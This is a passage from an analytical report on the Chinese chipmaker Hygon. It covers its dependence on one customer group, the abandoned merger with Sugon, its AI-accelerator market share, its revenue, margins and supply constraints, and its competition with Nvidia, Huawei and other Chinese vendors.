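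Company A's identity is unknown. Sugon is an obvious candidate, but the description of Company A fits an affiliate of a shareholder better than a shareholder itself, and the notes list a shareholder with more than 5 per cent separately, as "Company D".

Company A was already a major customer in 2024, when it bought 3.69 billion yuan of Hygon's products, including through distributors, or 40 per cent of Hygon's sales. In 2025 its purchases more than doubled, while Hygon's sales to everyone else rose by only 14 per cent, from 5.47 to 6.23 billion yuan. Company A's group thus accounted for about 86 per cent of Hygon's sales growth that year.

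At the end of December 2025, Company A's group had paid Hygon 2.0 billion yuan for goods not yet delivered, 99 per cent of all such advance payments. The group also owed Hygon 2.2 billion yuan for goods already delivered, more than half of what all customers owed. Hygon therefore had large orders in hand for 2026, but it depended heavily on one group's plans and ability to pay.

The share of Hygon's revenue that comes from the state can't be calculated, because the company breaks down its sales by product, region and sales channel, but not by type of user. Its method of counting customers also hides some of the state's role. Hygon counts companies under the same controller as one customer, unless their only link is a state body that manages public assets. Several state-owned server makers could therefore appear as separate customers even if the same government agency owned them all.

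The evidence suggests that the state matters to Hygon more as a buyer than as a source of subsidies. Hygon recorded 257 million yuan of government grants as income in 2025, about 7 per cent of its pre-tax profit. Losing the grants would hurt, but far less than losing orders from Xinchuang and state-owned companies. Most of the DCU users that Hygon names are public bodies or state-owned companies, and procurement rules protect its CPUs from competition with Intel and AMD in part of the market.

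### The abandoned merger with Sugon

In May 2025 Hygon and its largest shareholder, Sugon, announced plans to merge. Hygon would absorb Sugon by issuing new shares to Sugon's shareholders in exchange for their existing ones. It would also raise money by selling shares to up to 35 other investors. Hygon's shares stopped trading on 26 May, its board approved the outline of the deal on 6 June, and trading resumed on 10 June.

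The merger would have put chip design and the construction of servers and computing clusters in one company. Hygon's engineers could have planned a chip together with the machine around it, and the company could have sold complete systems directly to computing centres. Chips that Hygon supplied to Sugon would have become internal transfers instead of sales. The merger also carried a commercial risk, because Hygon would have started competing with other server makers that buy its chips, including at least two of its five largest customers.

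Hygon's board dropped the merger plan on 9 December 2025. In a call with investors the next day, recorded in 海光信息's *投资者关系活动记录表* (2025), Sugon's general manager, Li Jun, blamed the size of the deal, the number of parties involved and changes in the market since the spring. He said the two sides had kept trying until the last moment, and he still believed a merger would have cut costs and sped up technical work. But he said they could cooperate as separate companies, with Sugon building computing infrastructure and Hygon designing chips.

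## How large is Hygon's share, and what limits it?

Hygon ships about 2 to 3 per cent of the AI accelerators sold in China, according to estimates from the market research firm IDC. It also sells CPUs, so the company is bigger than its accelerator share suggests, but it doesn't disclose how much of its revenue comes from each product.

### Hygon's share of shipments

Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026), a Reuters story on IDC's figures, reports that about 4 million accelerator cards were shipped in China in 2025. Chinese vendors supplied 1.65 million of them, and Hygon supplied 5 per cent of those, or about 82,000 cards. Because IDC gives the percentage as a whole number, the true figure could be between 74,000 and 91,000.

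Hygon had 3 per cent of China's whole AI-chip market in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's 34 per cent amounted to 678,000 cards, which implies a total market of about 2 million cards and about 60,000 for Hygon. Because the percentages are rounded, Hygon's figure could be anywhere from 50,000 to 71,000 cards.

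Hygon's share of the whole market rose from about 2 per cent in 2025 to 3 per cent. The 5 per cent figure isn't comparable with these because it leaves out Nvidia and AMD.

| Supplier | Cards, 2025 | Share of whole market | Cards, first half of 2026 | Share of whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | about 140,000 | 7% |
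| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | about 82,000 | 2% | about 60,000 | 3% |

Hygon seems to have gained share mainly because Nvidia shipped 44 per cent fewer cards in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Hygon supplied about 4.5 per cent of non-Nvidia cards in both periods, so it only kept pace with its other competitors. Huawei still ships almost ten times as many cards as Hygon.

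If the cards in the Zhengzhou cluster are DCUs, that one site holds as many as Hygon shipped in half a year.

### Why the estimates differ

Hygon's share of China's new computing power could be well below its share of cards, because cards differ in speed. On paper, Hygon's older K100 AI has a little under a quarter of the speed of Nvidia's H100 NVL, so 60,000 K100 AIs would match only about 14,000 H100 NVLs. Hygon's newer cards are probably faster, but IDC's figures don't break down its shipments by model. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) reports that IDC also did not specify which products made up Nvidia's 34 per cent, or whether they included the advanced B200 and B300.

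Research firms also disagree about which chips to count. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) covers only high-end accelerators for cloud data centres and forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million of them in 2026, 136 per cent more than in 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's 1.65 million. DIGITIMES expects Huawei to take more than 50 per cent of the domestic market, with Hygon, Cambricon, T-Head and Kunlunxin far behind.

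TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, instead measures shares of the AI server market. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports TrendForce's estimate that foreign suppliers had 34 per cent of that market in 2025 and will have 21 per cent in 2026. IDC gave Nvidia and AMD a combined 59 per cent of cards in 2025. The 25-point gap is far too large to come from rounding, so the two firms must be measuring different things, and figures from one can't be used to extend a trend from the other.

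### Revenue and profit

Hygon's accounts give firmer figures for the company as a whole. In 2025, revenue rose 57 per cent to 14.38 billion yuan and net profit rose 32 per cent to 2.54 billion. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue was 14.95 billion yuan, 57.58 per cent more than in the same period of 2025 and more than in all of that year. The quarterly figures show growth slowing.

| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Growth on a year earlier | Net profit (billion yuan) | Growth on a year earlier |
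|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 14.38 | 57% | 2.54 | 32% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.03 | 68% | 0.69 | 36% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 5.07 | 65% | 1.11 | 60% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 5.86 | 45% | 1.05 | 38% |

Hygon attributes the growth to demand for AI and to Chinese customers now buying domestic chips because of market forces rather than government policy. The 2025 accounts offer only limited support for the second explanation, since most of that year's growth came from a single related customer.

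Profit has grown more slowly than revenue partly because Hygon has been awarding shares to staff, which counts as an expense. Without that expense, net profit for the nine months would have risen 76.9 per cent instead of 45 per cent, according to *海光信息Q3营收同比增长45.46%，AI驱动高端芯片需求持续攀升* (张, 2026). Hygon spent another 4.47 billion yuan, or 30 per cent of revenue, on research and development.

*Hygon's revenue jumps 58% on AI chip demand* (Li, 2026) reports that Hygon's results fell short of the market's expectations and that its share price slumped 51 per cent. Expectations had been very high. In late February 2026 a share cost 246 yuan, about 224 times Hygon's 2025 earnings per share of 1.10 yuan. At that price, the shares could fall a long way even while the business was growing quickly.

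The accounts combine CPUs and DCUs, so these figures don't show how much Hygon earns from AI accelerators. IDC's card count isn't enough to calculate it either, because the average price of a DCU is unknown. For 82,000 cards, each additional 10,000 yuan in average price would add about 0.8 billion yuan to DCU revenue.

Comparing Hygon's revenue with that of other AI chip companies is misleading, because Hygon's includes an unknown amount from CPUs for ordinary servers. *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges* (Cao, 2026) lists Hygon's revenue forecast for the first half of 2026, 8.5 to 9.3 billion yuan, alongside a forecast of 1.65 to 1.75 billion yuan for Moore Threads, which designs graphics processors. Hygon's actual revenue for the period was 9.10 billion yuan.

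### How reliable are brokers' forecasts?

Brokers who follow Hygon have predicted its sales better than its profits. In *算力领跑，国产之光*, a Minsheng Securities research note from May 2025, 方, 吕 and 李 (2025) forecast that Hygon would have revenue of 13.82 billion yuan that year and a net profit of 3.07 billion. Revenue was 4 per cent higher than forecast and profit was 17 per cent lower. Gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the chips) was under 58 per cent, compared with a forecast of 64 per cent, and selling expenses were 633 million yuan, compared with a forecast of 262 million.

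章 (2026), an analyst at Shanghai Securities, made the same kind of error in January 2026, when 2025 was already over. He forecast 2025 revenue of 13.06 billion yuan and a profit of 2.80 billion. Actual revenue was 10 per cent higher than he forecast, and profit was 9 per cent lower.

Both notes recommended the shares. Brokers earn commission when their clients trade, and Minsheng discloses that it may own shares in the companies it covers and may be seeking investment banking work from them. Its forecasts may still be right, but its praise needs checking. For example, Minsheng claims that Hygon's first DCU matched Nvidia's A100 on the relevant measures, but its own table lists 32 GB of memory and 1,024 GB per second of bandwidth for the DCU, compared with 80 GB and 2,039 GB per second for the A100.

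何 (2026), in *一季度预计高速增长，CPU+DCU 双轮驱动公司成长*, rated the shares a "trading buy" in February 2026, a less positive rating than the "buy" of April 2025.

### Factories and the Entity List

Hygon relies on other companies to make its chips, and it has been on the US Entity List since 2019. In its annual report, Hygon warns that it has few suppliers and that some of them sell things it could not easily get elsewhere. If the Entity List or other political pressure led such a supplier to stop working with Hygon, finding a replacement would be costly and would harm production and research. Its five largest suppliers, which Hygon does not name, accounted for 53 per cent of its purchases in 2025.

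Hygon's dependence is documented, but most evidence of a factory capacity shortage concerns the Chinese industry as a whole. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) describes access to advanced chip manufacturing, HBM and advanced packaging as "severely constrained". DIGITIMES also points to low yields, meaning too many of the chips on each wafer are faulty.

Hygon very probably faces these problems too. The Minsheng analysts list its first DCU as a 7-nanometre chip and describe US controls on contract manufacturing at anything finer than 16 nanometres. Hygon reports that the contractors who package and test its chips were short of capacity in 2025 and that this raised its costs.

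Hygon has responded by stockpiling. 张 reports that between the end of 2025 and the end of September 2026, its inventory grew from 6.4 to 8.9 billion yuan and its advance payments to suppliers doubled from 2.9 to 5.9 billion. Hygon said it wanted to secure supply for its planned sales. The inventory equals about a year's cost of sales at the 2026 rate, though some of it is unfinished chips and materials. Hygon also claims to have put together a complete domestic supply chain for packaging.

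The stockpile protects Hygon against a short interruption, but it is expensive. Hygon's operations used 2.4 billion yuan more cash than they brought in during the nine months, compared with a net 2.3 billion brought in a year earlier, and its long-term loans rose from 0.5 to 2.1 billion. If newer chips make the stockpile obsolete, Hygon will also have to write down its value, a risk the company acknowledges in its annual report.

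### Memory supply

A shortage of HBM should affect the DCU much more than the CPU, because ordinary server CPUs use cheaper memory. DIGITIMES and TrendForce both describe HBM as scarce for Chinese chipmakers, but there is much less evidence that the shortage has held back Hygon. 中财网's *海光信息Q4业绩提速在即 新一代CPU DCU落地放量* (2026), a short item on the company's results and on brokers' research, attributes the slower growth in the third quarter to tight HBM supply and late deliveries. It names no broker and gives no quantities. Hygon's own risk warnings mention rising material prices but do not specifically mention HBM.

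The same item reports a more hopeful view that more HBM is becoming available and that Hygon will book delayed DCU orders in the fourth quarter. That quarter's results should help show whether this is right.

Hygon could also avoid the shortage by using GDDR6, as it apparently did in the K100 AI, but GDDR6's lower bandwidth would make inference slower.

### Rising costs

The best evidence of this limit is in Hygon's accounts. The gross margin on its processors fell by 5.9 percentage points in 2025, to 57.8 per cent. Sales rose by 57 per cent, while spending rose by 126 per cent on materials and by 45 per cent on packaging and testing. Hygon blames higher prices for raw materials and memory, as well as the shortage of packaging capacity.

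The margin fell further in the first quarter of 2026, to 55.6 per cent, according to a broker's note, *26Q1 业绩同比稳健增长，关注今年国产算力客户放量节奏* (2026). Hygon's supporters reply that the margin has passed its low point. 中财网's *海光信息双芯放量叠加AI推理爆发 保供能力成核心驱动力* (2026) reports that it recovered to 58.7 per cent in the third quarter, up 3.8 points from the second.

That figure isn't attributed to a named broker, but it is consistent with Hygon's published accounts. The three quarterly margins imply a cost of sales of 6.49 billion yuan for the nine months, which matches what Hygon reported. The margin therefore did recover, but one quarter doesn't establish a trend, and the margin is still about five points below its 2024 level.

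### Weaker software than CUDA

DIGITIMES lists the dominance of Nvidia's CUDA as a limit on all Chinese vendors. In its annual report, Hygon similarly calls the software and partners around a chip the most stubborn barrier in the industry, because users choose hardware that runs their programs and developers write for hardware that has users. The work that research teams have had to do to move programs and models to Hygon's DCU is direct evidence of this barrier.

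Hygon replies that its "CUDA-like" design makes this work easier, that it has opened up its AI software to other developers, and that its alliance of partners has more than 6,000 members. The alliance also covers CPUs, so its size doesn't measure support for the DCU.

Three supporters, 方, 吕 and 李, claim that Chinese chips running DeepSeek models in clusters reach 92 per cent of the A100's utilisation (the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice) and cost 40 per cent less for the same computing power. They don't name the chips or describe the test, so the claim can't be credited to Hygon. Because utilisation is relative to each chip's own theoretical speed, a chip with high utilisation can still be slower than the A100.

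### Larger rivals

Huawei's lead in shipments gives software developers more reason to support its chips first. T-Head and Kunlunxin each have a guaranteed customer in their parent company. Deng reports that TrendForce expects chips designed by Chinese internet companies to take 23 per cent of the AI server market in 2026. Hygon can probably win little of that share.

Hygon also divides its engineers between CPUs and DCUs, its AI chips, while Cambricon concentrates on AI. Hygon's annual report lists 4.09 billion yuan spent in 2025 on research projects still in progress. About 70 per cent went to projects for CPUs alone, 17 per cent to one for DCUs alone, and the rest to work that serves both. The list leaves out a DCU project that finished during the year, so it understates the DCU's share, but CPUs clearly receive most of the money.

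Hygon claims to be the only Chinese company selling both an x86 server CPU and a CUDA-like accelerator on a large scale, and presents this as a strength because it can design the two to work together. The company also cites an IDC forecast that shipments of servers with accelerators in China will rise from 985,000 in 2025 to 2.72 million in 2029. If Hygon kept its present share, its shipments would nearly triple over that period, provided it could get enough chips made.

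### Nvidia's hold on frontier training

Chinese chips have gained more ground in the overall market than in training the most capable models. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) describes a growing role for Huawei, T-Head, Cambricon and Hygon, but with Nvidia still dominant in frontier training. That Hygon is limited in such training is an inference from the lack of any known DCU project on the scale of Meituan's LongCat-2.0.

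Hygon's supporters expect a new flagship DCU to enter mass production soon, and Hygon says its latest software supports training across large groups of linked chips. The supporters also argue that future demand will come largely from inference. Hygon claims that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use 20 to 30 times as many tokens as a chatbot and need CPUs to coordinate the work as well as accelerators to run the models. If these claims are right, Hygon could sell many more CPUs and accelerators without taking frontier training from Nvidia, although it would still have to compete with Huawei and the other Chinese suppliers.
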